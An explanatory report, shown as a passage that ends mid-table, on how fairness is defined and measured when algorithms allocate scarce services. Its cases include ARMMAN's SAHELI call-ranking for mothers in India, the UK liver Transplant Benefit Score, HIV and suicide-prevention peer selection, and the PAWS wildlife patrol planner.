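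The best evidence on how much fairness requirements would reduce the benefits of a real service comes from Los Angeles. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) uses the county's records to design a policy for allocating housing. Each person joins the queue for the type of help for which her predicted outcome most exceeds an estimate of the good that the same resource could do for somebody else. To make the policy fair, the researchers adjust these estimates for different groups. They estimate that their policies would raise the rate of exits from homelessness by 5.16 per cent, or about 500 people a year, and that requiring parity by race, in either allocation or outcomes, would reduce this gain very little.

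These are estimates from past decisions, and they could be wrong if caseworkers knew things about their clients that the records leave out. The adjustment also uses race, which may not be lawful everywhere. But if the estimates are right, equal allocation and equal outcomes differ little in efficiency in Los Angeles, and the authority would have to choose between them on other grounds.

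## What did a maternal health charity in India want, and did its system deliver it?

For more than three years, ARMMAN used an algorithm to choose which women its staff would call, whereas the effects of the Los Angeles housing policies have only been estimated from past records. The charity told the researchers which women it wanted the calls to favour. An audit found that the calls did favour them, although the algorithm's objective did not require it.

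### What ARMMAN wanted

Health workers sign women up for ARMMAN's programme, mMitra, at hospitals or at home. Each woman receives recorded messages of one or two minutes, matched to her stage of pregnancy or her baby's age, until about a year after the birth. About 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, according to *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022).

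The charity's first aim was to keep women listening to its phone messages. Health workers who call can explain what the messages are for, correct a delivery date, or move the messages to a time when the woman can pick up. ARMMAN describes its approach as "tech plus touch", so the researchers automated the choice of whom to call and left the conversations to health workers.

ARMMAN also wanted every woman to keep the basic service, including the option of requesting a call. Verma, Singh and colleagues explain in *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care* that a woman can do this for free by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up. Few women seem to do so. Mate and colleagues note that women in the 2021 trial requested less than 10 per cent as many calls as ARMMAN's staff initiated. That is fewer than about 160 requests in seven weeks from more than 7,600 women.

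ARMMAN wanted to favour women with lower incomes and less education when allocating the scarce calls that its staff initiated. The researchers had worked with public health and field experts to identify signs of social disadvantage that they could check. This goal differs from allocation parity, under which every group would receive calls at the same rate. It is closer to the principle of greatest need, with income and education as proxies for need. But the goal, as the researchers report it, does not specify how much to favour disadvantaged women, so even a very slight preference for poorer women would have met it.

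### How the system chose whom to call

The researchers named the system SAHELI, the Hindi word for a female friend, and ARMMAN began using it in April 2022. It kept the 2021 trial's restless bandit model and its ranking of women by the Whittle index, a score for how much a call would achieve, but the researchers had changed several other parts.

They now sorted women into 20 clusters instead of 40. Each cluster had one index for women who were currently listening and another for women who were not. Thousands of women therefore shared only 40 possible index values, which kept the computation small enough for a charity to run.

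A woman who has just enrolled has no listening history, so the researchers had to predict her cluster. They tried using her registration details, her listening in the first six weeks, and both together, and the average errors in the predicted probabilities were 0.40, 0.38 and 0.37 respectively. Verma and colleagues chose the registration details, despite the slightly larger error, because this method spread women more evenly across the clusters. If too many women fall into one cluster, they all have the same score and can't be ranked against each other.

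That choice affects fairness because a woman's education and income influence her place in the ranking from the start. Her own listening determines which of her cluster's two scores applies each week, but it doesn't move her to another cluster. An average error of 0.40 is also large for a probability, which ranges from 0 to 1. Some of that error is probably due to having only a few weeks of data for each woman, but the estimate for any individual is still rough.

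A phone app randomly divided each week's list among the health workers, who tried calling each woman up to three times. In 2022 ARMMAN could call about 1,000 women a week, while about 20,000 enrolled each month. Even if nobody had received a second call, the calls could have reached only about 22 per cent of newly enrolled women.

ARMMAN's rule against calling the same woman too often at first required a gap of three weeks between calls. In pilot tests, a first call got 30 per cent of non-listening women to start listening, but a repeat call three weeks later worked for only 20 per cent. The researchers and ARMMAN's experts therefore lengthened the gap to 12 weeks to make the calls more effective. A longer gap also leaves more calls for women who have not had one.

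The list ranked women by how much they were expected to gain from a call, not by need, but the health workers understood it differently. Verma and colleagues interviewed them and watched them at work for about 90 hours. One worker said the calls went better now because "we are targeting those who need this call the most".

### Did more women keep listening?

The 2021 trial compared the algorithm's choices with calls in order of enrolment, and both with a third group that got only the calls women requested. Mate and colleagues measured the results in "engagement drops". If E(t) is the number of women in a group who listened in week t, and E(0) is the number who listened just before the trial, then

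drops = [E(0) − E(1)] + [E(0) − E(2)] + … + [E(0) − E(7)].

A woman who stops listening and stays away for three weeks adds three drops to the total.

| Group | Women | Listening at the start | Drops in seven weeks | Reduction compared with no staff-initiated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 7,668 | 3,571 | 1,322 | 32.0% |
| Order of enrolment | 7,668 | 3,647 | 1,843 | 5.2% |
| No staff-initiated calls | 7,667 | 3,661 | 1,944 | |

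The 32 per cent reduction refers to the drop in the number of listeners. In an average week, the third group had about 278 fewer listeners than at the start, and the algorithm's group had about 189 fewer. The algorithm's calls therefore kept about 89 more women listening in a typical week, or a little over 1 per cent of the group. The staff who made the calls did not know which group a woman belonged to, so they could not have tried harder with the women the algorithm chose.

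The difference between the algorithm and no staff-initiated calls has a p-value of 0.044, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 times in 100. The evidence is weaker for the difference between the algorithm and calls in order of enrolment, where the p-value of 0.098 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. This second comparison matters more for fairness, because it measures how much benefit a charity gives up when it lets women take turns. The best estimate is that taking turns loses most of the benefit, but the trial leaves real doubt about how much.

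Other figures from the trial support the same conclusion. Among the non-listening women whom staff called in the first week, 31.2 per cent of those chosen by the algorithm were listening by the seventh week, compared with 13.7 per cent of those called in order of enrolment.

The researchers compared 5,000 women who registered with the deployed system between February and April 2022 with 5,000 others from similar backgrounds who received no live calls. After 12 weeks, the group without calls had 1,075 engagement drops, and SAHELI had prevented 328, or 30.5 per cent of that total. Over the three months, women in the SAHELI group also heard an average of about 12 seconds more of the messages. The researchers report this as a 46.4 per cent increase in exposure because they divide it by the decline in listening time in the other group. The 12 seconds are about a fifth of one typical message, although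 the average includes women who never got a call.

The gains were larger among women who had been listening least. In *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023) divided the women into quarters by how long they had listened in the month before the calls began. In the lowest quarter, listening rose by 69 seconds per woman with SAHELI and by 30 seconds without it, a difference more than three times the average gain for the whole group. Women close to their delivery date also gained more than those in early pregnancy. If low listening is a sign of need, then the women with the greatest need were largely the ones who gained most, even though the ranking was built for efficiency.

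A later trial tested a different way of training the model, called "decision-focused learning". In the original two-stage method, the researchers trained the model to predict each woman's transition probabilities as accurately as possible, then used the predictions to rank women. In the new method, they trained it to produce the ranking that would have led to the most listening in past data, even if some predictions became less accurate. They randomly assigned 9,000 women to three groups of 3,000, and ARMMAN called 300 women a week from each of two groups for six weeks.

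The group without calls had 1,765 drops. Verma and colleagues report that decision-focused learning prevented 560 of these, or about 31 per cent, while the two-stage method prevented 181, or about 10 per cent. Decision-focused learning was clearly better in this trial, but the two-stage method, which resembles the one ARMMAN first deployed, did much worse than expected from the 2021 trial. The benefit of the calls evidently depends on the women, the season and the details of the model as well as on the general approach.

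### Did listening change what mothers did?

Listening is only a proxy for health, so the researchers also studied what mothers did. They randomly assigned 34,453 women to two groups, only one of which could receive calls. In that group, staff called about 35 per cent of the women. In the other, the algorithm identified the women it would have chosen for a call, but nobody called them. The researchers could then compare these women with similar women who had been called.

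Interviewers telephoned 3,024 of these women three months after their expected delivery dates, without knowing which group each woman was in. They completed 1,554 interviews, or about 51 per cent. Verma and colleagues highlight three questions in their 2026 retrospective, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Question | Average score without a call | Average score with a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she still taking calcium pills? | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
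| Is she still taking iron pills? | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| What did the baby weigh at birth? | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

The retrospective describes all three differences as statistically significant, but the result for iron misses the 0.05 threshold. The interviews also covered other health topics, and the more questions a survey contains, the more likely some will show a difference by chance. The birth-weight question is also hard to interpret. Verma and colleagues take a high score as a sign that the mother has kept track of her baby's weight, but they counted "2.5" and "more than 2.5" (presumably in kilograms) as correct, so the score also depends on how heavy the babies were.

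With those reservations, the calcium result is reasonable evidence that the calls changed what some mothers did, or at least what they told interviewers. An increase from 24 to 31 per cent is worthwhile given how little a phone call costs. But this study compared calls with no calls, so it can't show whether choosing women by algorithm led to better health than calling them in order of enrolment or calling the poorest first would have.

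The project ended in the summer of 2025. Verma and colleagues reported that more than 350,000 mothers had benefited, well short of the one million forecast in the earlier papers for the end of 2023. The 350,000 figure probably counts all the women whom SAHELI considered for a call. The 2022 paper already gave a figure of about 100,000, but 1,000 calls a week since April could have reached fewer than 40,000 women by the end of that year. Most of the mothers in the total may therefore never have had a call through SAHELI.

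### Did the calls favour the women ARMMAN had in mind?

After SAHELI was in use, the researchers compared the women it had chosen with all the women enrolled. They report the following figures.

| | Share of women enrolled | Share of women called |
|---|---|---|
| No formal education | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Household income of 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month | about 30% | almost 40% |

Women without formal education were about twice as likely as other women to receive a call, and women in the income band were about one and a half times as likely. Verma and colleagues conclude that this is in line with ARMMAN's goals, and they are right based on these figures.

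The audit has limits. Its income figures describe only one band, which excludes households with less than 5,000 rupees a month. The researchers looked at education and income separately, so the results could hide a group that is disadvantaged in both ways and still misses out on calls. They also counted calls without measuring their effect. If women without schooling were less likely to keep listening after a call, they could receive twice as many calls and still fall further behind.

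A more basic problem is that the algorithm was not designed to favour anyone. Its objective counted weeks of listening regardless of who listened, and education and income mattered only because they helped to predict a woman's cluster. The most likely explanation for the audit's result is that women with less education and lower incomes tended to fall into clusters where the model predicted that calls would make a large difference.

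The result could easily have been different. Suppose women without schooling have a 0.10 chance of listening next week without a call and a 0.40 chance with one, while for other women the chances are 0.30 and 0.50. Under the same assumptions as in the example of Asha, Bina and Chitra, the Whittle index is 0.96 for women without schooling and 0.39 for the others, so the first group gets the calls. Now suppose a call raises the chance for women without schooling only to 0.20, perhaps because many of them share a phone with a husband who takes it to work. Their index falls to 0.32, so the algorithm puts the other women first, even though women without schooling are in greater need than before because a call no longer helps them much.

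ARMMAN could protect its preference by building it into the objective. If each week of listening by a woman without schooling counted as 2, her index in the second case would double to 0.64 and she would again be ahead. The charity would have to choose the size of the extra weight, although researchers have since tried to learn suitable rewards from its own risk score. In 2022 Verma and colleagues wrote that building such priorities more directly into the objective could be important future work.

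Their 2023 article repeats the audit but no longer mentions that future work. It describes the group that makes up 2.8 per cent of enrolments as women who had very little formal education or were illiterate, whereas in 2022 they described the same group as having no formal education. This small difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the audit, because some women with a year or two of school would fit only the 2023 definition.

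A single audit also can't show that later versions of the system are fair. Decision-focused learning changes which errors the model makes, so it can change which women rank highest. ARMMAN would have needed to check the calls again after each change, and to decide beforehand what result would count as a failure. An audit done after the calls can show that the poorest women missed out on them, but by then many of those women may have left the programme.

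### A fairness measure that would penalise the charity's preference

Three of SAHELI's researchers later proposed a way to account for fairness in the ranking. Their method, described in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Singh, Tambe and Taneja, 2024), measures how much the people selected differ from the whole population and adds a penalty for that difference to the optimisation. In a first test on real data from a maternal and child health programme, it seemed able to improve fairness without making the selections less effective.

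Their measure uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. Let pᵢ be the share of the population in category i, and qᵢ the share of those selected. One form of the divergence is

D = q₁ × log(q₁ / p₁) + q₂ × log(q₂ / p₂) + …

It is zero when each category's share of the selections equals its share of the population, and positive otherwise. The other form swaps p and q, which changes the numbers but not the general behaviour.

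ARMMAN's education figures show why the charity might object. The table divides women into those with and without formal education and uses natural logarithms.

| Share of calls to women without formal education | Divergence, selected women first | Divergence, population first |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8%, the same as their share of enrolments | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5%, as in the audit | 0.0105 | 0.0085 |
| 0.5%, a case of neglect | 0.0147 | 0.0255 |

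Either form of the divergence penalises SAHELI for calling women without schooling at twice their share of enrolments, even though ARMMAN wanted this. Neglecting these women receives a larger penalty in this example, but milder neglect might not. With the selected women first, giving them 5.5 per cent of the calls incurs about the same penalty as giving them 0.8 per cent. An algorithm that minimised the divergence would therefore treat the charity's preferred outcome as no better than one in which women without schooling got less than a third of their proportionate share.

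The effect of this would depend on the weight of the penalty. With a small weight, women without schooling might still rank higher whenever calls helped them most. But the penalty would always pull the calls back towards proportional shares.

The measure makes more sense for characteristics that should not affect who gets calls. If ARMMAN wanted women of every religion to receive calls in proportion to their numbers, too many calls to one group would be as wrong as too few, and Singh and colleagues' approach would detect both. For education and income, the charity could replace the population shares with target shares, so that the divergence would be zero when the calls favoured poorer women by exactly the intended amount. Alternatively, it could apply a penalty only when a disadvantaged group got less than its share. The first option requires ARMMAN to decide how much priority is enough,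 while the second would discourage neglect of these women but would not give them priority.

### What the audit could not cover

In 2021, the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, published official principles for responsible AI, under which systems should not discriminate by characteristics such as caste and religion. ARMMAN deliberately does not collect data on caste or religion for mMitra. Verma and colleagues present this as one of the programme's privacy protections, and it also prevents the algorithm from using either characteristic directly.

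Not recording caste and religion also prevents anyone from checking for indirect discrimination. The registration details include preferred language, education and income, all of which may differ between castes and religious groups. The ranking could therefore favour or neglect one of these groups, and the published audit would not show it. ARMMAN could perhaps ask a sample of women about their caste and religion in a voluntary survey and keep the answers away from the algorithm, but it would still be asking poor women for sensitive information that they might reasonably prefer to keep private.

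Kilkari, a much larger programme of recorded health messages that ARMMAN helps the Indian government run, has no demographic data, so nobody could carry out even the education and income audit there. A ranking could not deliberately give priority to poorer women either, because there would be no way to identify them.

In mMitra, SAHELI did not rank women who had listened to no messages in the past six weeks. ARMMAN had explained that these women often had a wrong or disconnected number, or were not pregnant, so a call would be wasted. That is a sensible reason, but women can also go six weeks without listening for other reasons. In the 2021 trial, about 48 per cent of the women had an estimated chance below 0.2 of starting to listen again in any given week if they were not called. A woman whose chance is exactly 0.2 will go six weeks without listening about 26 per cent of the time, even if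 her phone works and her details are correct.

Some of these women might have a problem that a call could solve. The researchers contacted beneficiaries a year after a health worker had called them, and 134 remembered the conversation. Eleven said they listened more regularly because the health worker had changed the time of the messages, and 13 because she had corrected the delivery date. Four replied that they had not asked their wives, which suggests that husbands sometimes answer the phone. A woman who can't get to the phone when the message arrives may look the same in the data as one whose number is wrong.

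The audit compared the women called with everyone enrolled, so it would have shown if the six-week rule had greatly reduced calls to women without schooling as a group. It could not show what happened to the women in that group who hadn't heard a message for six weeks. They could still request a call, but they may not have remembered that they could. One health worker told the researchers that many women forget they registered.

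In 2022 Verma and colleagues included the fairness of AI models among their lessons from the project. The 2026 retrospective lists five lessons: to value good decisions over accurate predictions, to use models designed for scarcity, to measure health behaviour as well as listening, to support health workers without replacing them, and to test the whole system together with the charity. Fairness is not on the list, and the retrospective does not update the audit.

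## How do other health organisations understand fairness?

ARMMAN's researchers published an audit of who had received its calls, but few people in public health seem to do the same. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 people who work with machine learning in Dutch public health, and only seven listed audit reports among the steps they had taken to improve fairness. Transplant services have had to be much more explicit about fairness, because they decide which named patient gets a liver and which ones keep waiting.

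### What people in public health know and do

Altamirano and colleagues invited 33 experts for interviews. Four accepted, and their answers shaped the survey, which ran from February to August 2025. Thirty respondents worked at universities, 20 in hospitals and 16 in government. More than half called themselves academics or researchers, so the results represent people who build and study models better than they represent people who run health programmes. The sample is also too small and informal to give reliable percentages for the country.

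When asked what algorithmic fairness means, 21 respondents described equal treatment, 20 described the protection of certain personal characteristics, 14 described fair outcomes, and 5 mentioned reducing inequality. Only 15 said they understood the subject strongly or fully. Thirty-seven said their organisation offered no training in it, and none kept up with it through in-house training.

Forty-nine respondents looked for bias by testing how their results changed under different assumptions, and 38 discussed it informally. Ten used fairness metrics, and eight asked outsiders for a review. Thirty-three had done nothing to reduce bias, and 41 did not monitor fairness at all. The problem often begins at the start of a project, since 42 said their projects had defined fairness minimally or not at all. Altamirano and colleagues recommend writing a definition into the design requirements and linking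 every report of bias to a correction.

Respondents also ranked five aims for a system that makes health recommendations. The last column gives the nearest idea from earlier sections.

| Aim | Average rank (1 is highest) | Nearest idea |
|---|---|---|
| No income group gets worse recommendations | 2.12 | Protecting the worst-off |
| Recommendations are equal across groups | 2.74 | Allocation parity |
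| People with similar health needs get equal recommendations | 2.94 | Parity conditional on need |
| Urgent needs come first | 3.21 | Greatest need |
| Recommendations change over time | 4.08 | None |

The middle three averages are close together, so the order among them means little. For the sake of fairness, 45 respondents would accept a small loss of accuracy, 20 would accept a larger one, and seven would accept none. But a programme can give the same recommendation to as many people as it likes, which it cannot do with a liver.

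### How Britain decides who gets a liver

British hospitals carried out 785 whole-liver transplants in the year to March 2025, and 584 adults were on the active waiting list at the end of it, according to NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the transplant service considered three goals when it designed its present scheme. Livers could go to the sickest patients (need), to those who would live longest afterwards (utility), or to those who would gain the most extra life (benefit). These are the three principles Das found in other institutions: greatest need, best final state and greatest gain.

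Until 2018, a liver donated in Britain usually went to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors gave it to the patient in greatest need. A working group began comparing alternatives in 2013. It wanted few deaths on the waiting list and long survival, counted from the day a patient joined the list. It recommended giving each liver to the patient who would gain most from it, as the best way to achieve both aims. Britain adopted this principle, which also underlies ARMMAN's ranking.

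NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how the service allocates a liver after a donor's brain death. The service first offers the liver to several priority groups, including people whose own liver has suddenly failed. If none of them takes it, a computer picks one of two lists at random, with a 90 per cent chance of picking the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer and a 10 per cent chance of picking the list of patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching caused by liver disease.

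On the larger list, the computer leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms and gives priority to certain blood groups. It then calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient. One statistical model predicts how long she would live without a transplant, and another how long she would live with this particular liver. The models use 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor and the match. The score is

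expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant,

counting only the first five years. The service offers the liver to the patient with the highest score, and her transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer. If it declines, the offer passes to the next patient.

The five-year limit matters a great deal, as two invented patients show.

| | Age | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
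|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 30 | 3 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Margaret | 65 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |

Margaret comes first, although Daniel would gain more than twice as many years. Extending the limit to ten years would not change the order, because she would gain nine years and he would gain seven. Daniel would come first only if the limit exceeded 14 years, and it is hard to predict that far ahead. There is also a case for putting Margaret first whatever the limit, because Daniel can wait a year or two for another liver and she can't.

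### The complaint from younger patients

The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reported that, for patients aged 26 to 39, the gap had been about 40 days before the 2018 change. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, makes the more serious charge that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they were.

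A longer wait for younger patients would not be unfair in itself if they were less ill. But modelling based on patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023 found that, by the standard British measure of severity, patients aged 25 to 49 were as ill as those aged 60 or over. The score's predictions for the two groups were still very different.

| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
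|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The score counts at most five years of life, or about 1,826 days. Both groups come close to that maximum with a transplant, and the score ignores the decades that a younger patient might live afterwards. Most of the difference between the groups comes from the predictions of life without a transplant. These may be partly right, but the records behind them are questionable evidence. When doctors gave livers to the sickest patients first, few very ill people waited long enough to show how long they would have lived without one.

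The modelling suggests that younger patients were disadvantaged but not completely excluded. Many had to be very severely ill before they were likely to receive an offer, while some older patients could reach the same score before they were ill enough to qualify for the list. The American and Eurotransplant programmes did not prioritise patients by age.

In April 2025, seven patient groups sent the service a joint response, which PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) reproduces. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood. The groups objected to the five-year limit and to the weight given to age, said that patients could not see how the score worked, and wanted the score to count quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to work and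 said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Other patients had thought about suicide. The score counts such suffering only if it also shortens life.

### What the transplant service replied, and what it changed

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives, and some evidence supports this. After 2018, the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and death rates became similar across the age range. The scheme came close to outcome parity between age groups in deaths while waiting, but it did much worse by younger patients when measured by time spent waiting or years of life gained. Mashiat and colleagues found the same difficulty in homelessness services, where a single allocation favoured different groups depending on the measure.

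Over a longer period the improvement is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* compares patients who joined the list before and after the change. Before it, 10 to 11 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Afterwards the figure ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted transplants and the supply of livers varied, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the score.

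The service has adjusted the score several times. An early presentation by NHS Blood and Transplant shows that the original version used 21 facts about the patient, including sex, and seven about the donor. In October 2022 the service updated the estimates in its models, and in May 2023 it stopped giving weight to whether patients without cancer were in hospital. It also changed the score to correct an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues had argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) that patients and clinicians need to understand the basis for such decisions.

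A formal review went further. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a September 2025 draft, describes the review's main recommendations. The service would move to a score based on need, which could include quality of life, and stop using age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support welcomed this but warned that risk of death alone would be a poor measure of need. It also complained that for more than five years the service had failed to make changes it had already agreed.

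Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would follow. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks most patients by benefit. If the service adopts the draft's approach, it will return to prioritising need, which it will define more broadly than it did before 2018.

### Public judgements of a kidney algorithm

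Missouri S&T's *Bridging Algorithmic Fairness and Human Perception in AI for Transplant* describes an experiment in which 85 members of the public on the survey site Prolific judged an algorithm's decisions about kidney transplants, saying whether they agreed with each one. The researchers used the answers to estimate how fairly the system seemed to treat different social groups, and compared these estimates with standard formal criteria for fairness. Many participants thought the outcomes were unfair even when the model met the criteria.

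This is evidence of a mismatch, but it doesn't establish what the participants wanted instead. Someone who disagrees with a decision may think that the model favours one group, or that it has misjudged the medical facts. The participants were also not experts. The Missouri S&T team suggests that clinicians might object, for example, to a system that treats demographic groups equally but gives a low priority to a patient whom doctors consider urgent. To find out what patients and clinicians think, the team proposes audits in which they would judge the model's outputs directly, and interactive games about transplant decisions. These are still plans, so the project hasn't yet shown what either group considers fair.

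### Homeless young people in Los Angeles

Public health researchers faced a different problem in the late 2010s, when they chose young people to pass on information or look out for their friends. Agencies that work with homeless young people like programmes led by peers, because many of these young people avoid ordinary health care and distrust adults. Social workers train a few "peer leaders" to spread information about preventing HIV. They had usually picked the young people with the most friends, but popular people often know one another, so they reach many of the same people.

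An algorithm called HEALER used a map of friendships to choose which young people to train as peer leaders. Perrault and colleagues describe pilots in communities of 60 young people, where social workers trained 12 in each community. The peer leaders HEALER chose reached about 75 per cent of the others, compared with about 25 per cent under the usual method of choosing the most popular young people. Between 30 and 40 per cent began testing for HIV, compared with none under the usual method. These results are striking, but the pilots were small, and a high overall percentage can hide a group that peer leaders hardly reach.

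The problem became visible in related work on suicide prevention, where people called "gatekeepers" are trained to notice warning signs in their friends and respond. A plan "covers" a young person if at least one trained friend is available. Because some gatekeepers will drop out, the algorithm looked for the plan with the best coverage in the worst case. Harvard's *Challenges in Fairness, Accountability, Transparency in AI for Social Good*, a set of teaching slides, gives the percentage of each racial group that a standard algorithm covered in five friendship networks.

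| Young people in the network | White | Black | Hispanic | Mixed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 70 | 36 | – | 86 | 95 |
| 117 | 78 | – | 42 | 76 | 67 |
| 118 | 88 | – | 33 | 95 | 69 |
| 165 | 96 | 77 | 69 | 73 | 28 |
| 182 | 44 | 85 | 70 | 77 | 72 |

Black or Hispanic young people had the lowest coverage in three networks, but white young people had the lowest in the largest network. The algorithm did not use race. The gaps probably arose because it chose gatekeepers with many friends, and small or poorly connected groups had fewer links to them.

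In 2019, Aida Rahmattalabi and colleagues added a maximin constraint, which required every group to reach a minimum coverage. The algorithm raised that minimum as far as it could while at least one plan still met it. From the plans that met the highest minimum, it chose the one with the highest total coverage. This raised coverage of the worst-covered group by up to 20 percentage points and reduced total coverage by at most 6.4 per cent across the five networks.

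A parallel study of HIV prevention used four networks of about 70 people and looked at ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. It tested maximin and a second rule, under which each group must do at least as well as it could alone with its share of the places for peer leaders. In a network with nine blue members, six green members and five places, the blue group's share is three places, with which it could reach an average of 4.5 of its members. The green group's share is two, enough to reach an average of 2.5. Any plan for the whole network must therefore reach, on average, at least 4.5 blue members and 2.5 green members. The fairness rules reduced the total number of people reached by roughly a tenth, although the researchers proved that in some artificial networks the loss has no limit.

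The agencies had wanted to reach young people whom other services missed, but the researchers expressed fairness as maximin and shares by group, and soon found faults in both. In one example from the Harvard slides, the plan with the highest total reaches 45 per cent of a blue group, 36 per cent of a red group and nobody in a green group. Maximin moves the only peer leader, which raises the green group's coverage to 5 per cent but cuts the red group's to 9 per cent and raises the blue group's to 55 per cent. The gap between the best-off and worst-off groups grows from 45 to 50 percentage points.

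Requiring similar coverage across groups can be worse still. In another example, the best plan reaches 56 per cent of one group and 22 per cent of the other. If the gap is limited to 25 percentage points, the best remaining plan reaches 36 and 17 per cent, so fewer people are reached in both groups.

By 2021 the researchers had turned to objectives with an adjustable aversion to inequality. A common form is

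W = N₁ × u₁^α / α + N₂ × u₂^α / α + …

where N is a group's size and u the share of it that the plan covers. With α at 1, this is simply the number of people covered. As α approaches 0, the best plan approaches the one that Nash welfare weighted by group size would choose, and a very negative α gives nearly the same answer as maximin. The objective always rises when any group's coverage rises, so it never chooses a plan that is worse for every group than another available plan. It can still widen gaps, however, and somebody has to choose α. An agency that says no group should miss out has not given a number.

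### Urgency, need and the people a ranking passes over

All these programmes make some provision for people a simple ranking would leave out, but in different ways. The British liver scheme puts patients whose livers have suddenly failed ahead of everyone with a benefit score. Among the patients in this group with a suitable blood group, the one who has waited longest comes first. Critically ill patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden collapse in someone already ill, now have priority too. One of their doctors told National Health Executive that they had gained access to transplants "for the first time", but nearly 20 per cent of those in the pilot still died.

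For patients with variant syndromes, the 10 per cent chance matches their share of people joining the list. This is a form of allocation parity between types of disease. Within the list, people are offered livers in order of waiting time. In NHS Blood and Transplant's figures, this list accounted for 10 per cent of the livers the computer allocated between the two lists, but about 8 per cent of the transplants that followed from named offers.

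Doctors can also make exceptions. Livers donated after the donor's heart has stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the recipient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors can help people whom the national score disadvantages. It wants centres to keep this discretion until the service has shown that a new score is fair. Discretion may help a patient whom the score ranks too low, but it also makes her chances depend on which centre treats her.

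Need attracts general sympathy, but what counts as need varies. The transplant service has mostly taken it to mean a risk of death, while patients include years of exhaustion or sleepless itching. ARMMAN used low income and little schooling as signs of need. The gatekeeper work left need out of its objective, so covering a young person with suicidal thoughts counted no more than covering anyone else. The Dutch respondents ranked urgent need below equality between groups, perhaps because most of them study populations and don't have to turn individual patients away.

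Patients also ask for things that a better allocation would not provide. PSC Support wants patients to be able to find out their scores and question them. A patient could be unable to do either, even if she received a liver at the right time under some formal criterion. The draft review recommended a tool for calculating scores and a process for appeals.

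## What does fairness mean to conservation agencies?

A wildlife agency sends patrols to areas of land, so formal criteria that compare groups of people don't apply directly to its decisions. Patrolling both halves of a park at the same rate would be a kind of allocation parity, but would make little sense if one half had ten times as many snares. A patrol also has more mixed effects than a phone call or a donated liver, because it may save an elephant, put rangers in danger and lead to the arrest of someone who lives nearby.

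An agency may therefore have to consider which species and areas its patrols protect, how rangers share the work and the danger, whether poor records put areas that rangers have seldom visited at a disadvantage, and how patrols affect local people. There is little direct evidence of what agencies think about these questions. Most of it consists of brief remarks in papers by researchers who worked with them and chose what to report.

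### How PAWS plans a patrol

Much of the technical work grew out of PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which computer scientists introduced in 2014. It predicts where rangers are likely to find snares and other signs of poaching, and uses these predictions to plan patrol routes.

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) divide a park into cells of one square kilometre and time into periods of two or three months. For each cell they record features such as forest cover, animal density and the distance to rivers, roads, villages and patrol posts, along with how far rangers travelled there in the previous period. The patrol records come from SMART, a program in which rangers log their routes and findings. They label a cell positive for a period if rangers found any sign of poaching there, and negative otherwise.

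A negative record may only mean that rangers missed a well-hidden snare, and in some parks more than 99 per cent of records are negative. PAWS deals with this by training several models, each with a different minimum patrol distance. For each model, it discards the negative records from cells where rangers covered less than that distance, but keeps every positive record, because a snare that rangers found was certainly there.

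The planner then looks for routes that produce the most detections with the available patrol time. For each cell, let g be the predicted chance of detecting poaching, which rises with the distance patrolled, and let ν be the uncertainty of that prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2019 version values a cell at

U = g × (1 − βν),

where β, also between 0 and 1, determines how heavily uncertainty counts. Xu and colleagues call the resulting patrols "risk-averse", but the risk they mean is that of finding nothing. The formula ignores danger to rangers.

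They report that allowing for uncertainty increased snare detection by 30 per cent on average. However, they calculated this figure by scoring both kinds of plan with U, not by counting extra snares found in a park. A plan designed to maximise U would almost certainly score at least as high as one that was not.

### What the field tests found

The field tests give better evidence about the predictions. In Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, the researchers chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and classed them as high, medium or low risk. They did not tell the rangers the risk levels. The table shows how many cells the rangers patrolled and in how many of those they found poaching.

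| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
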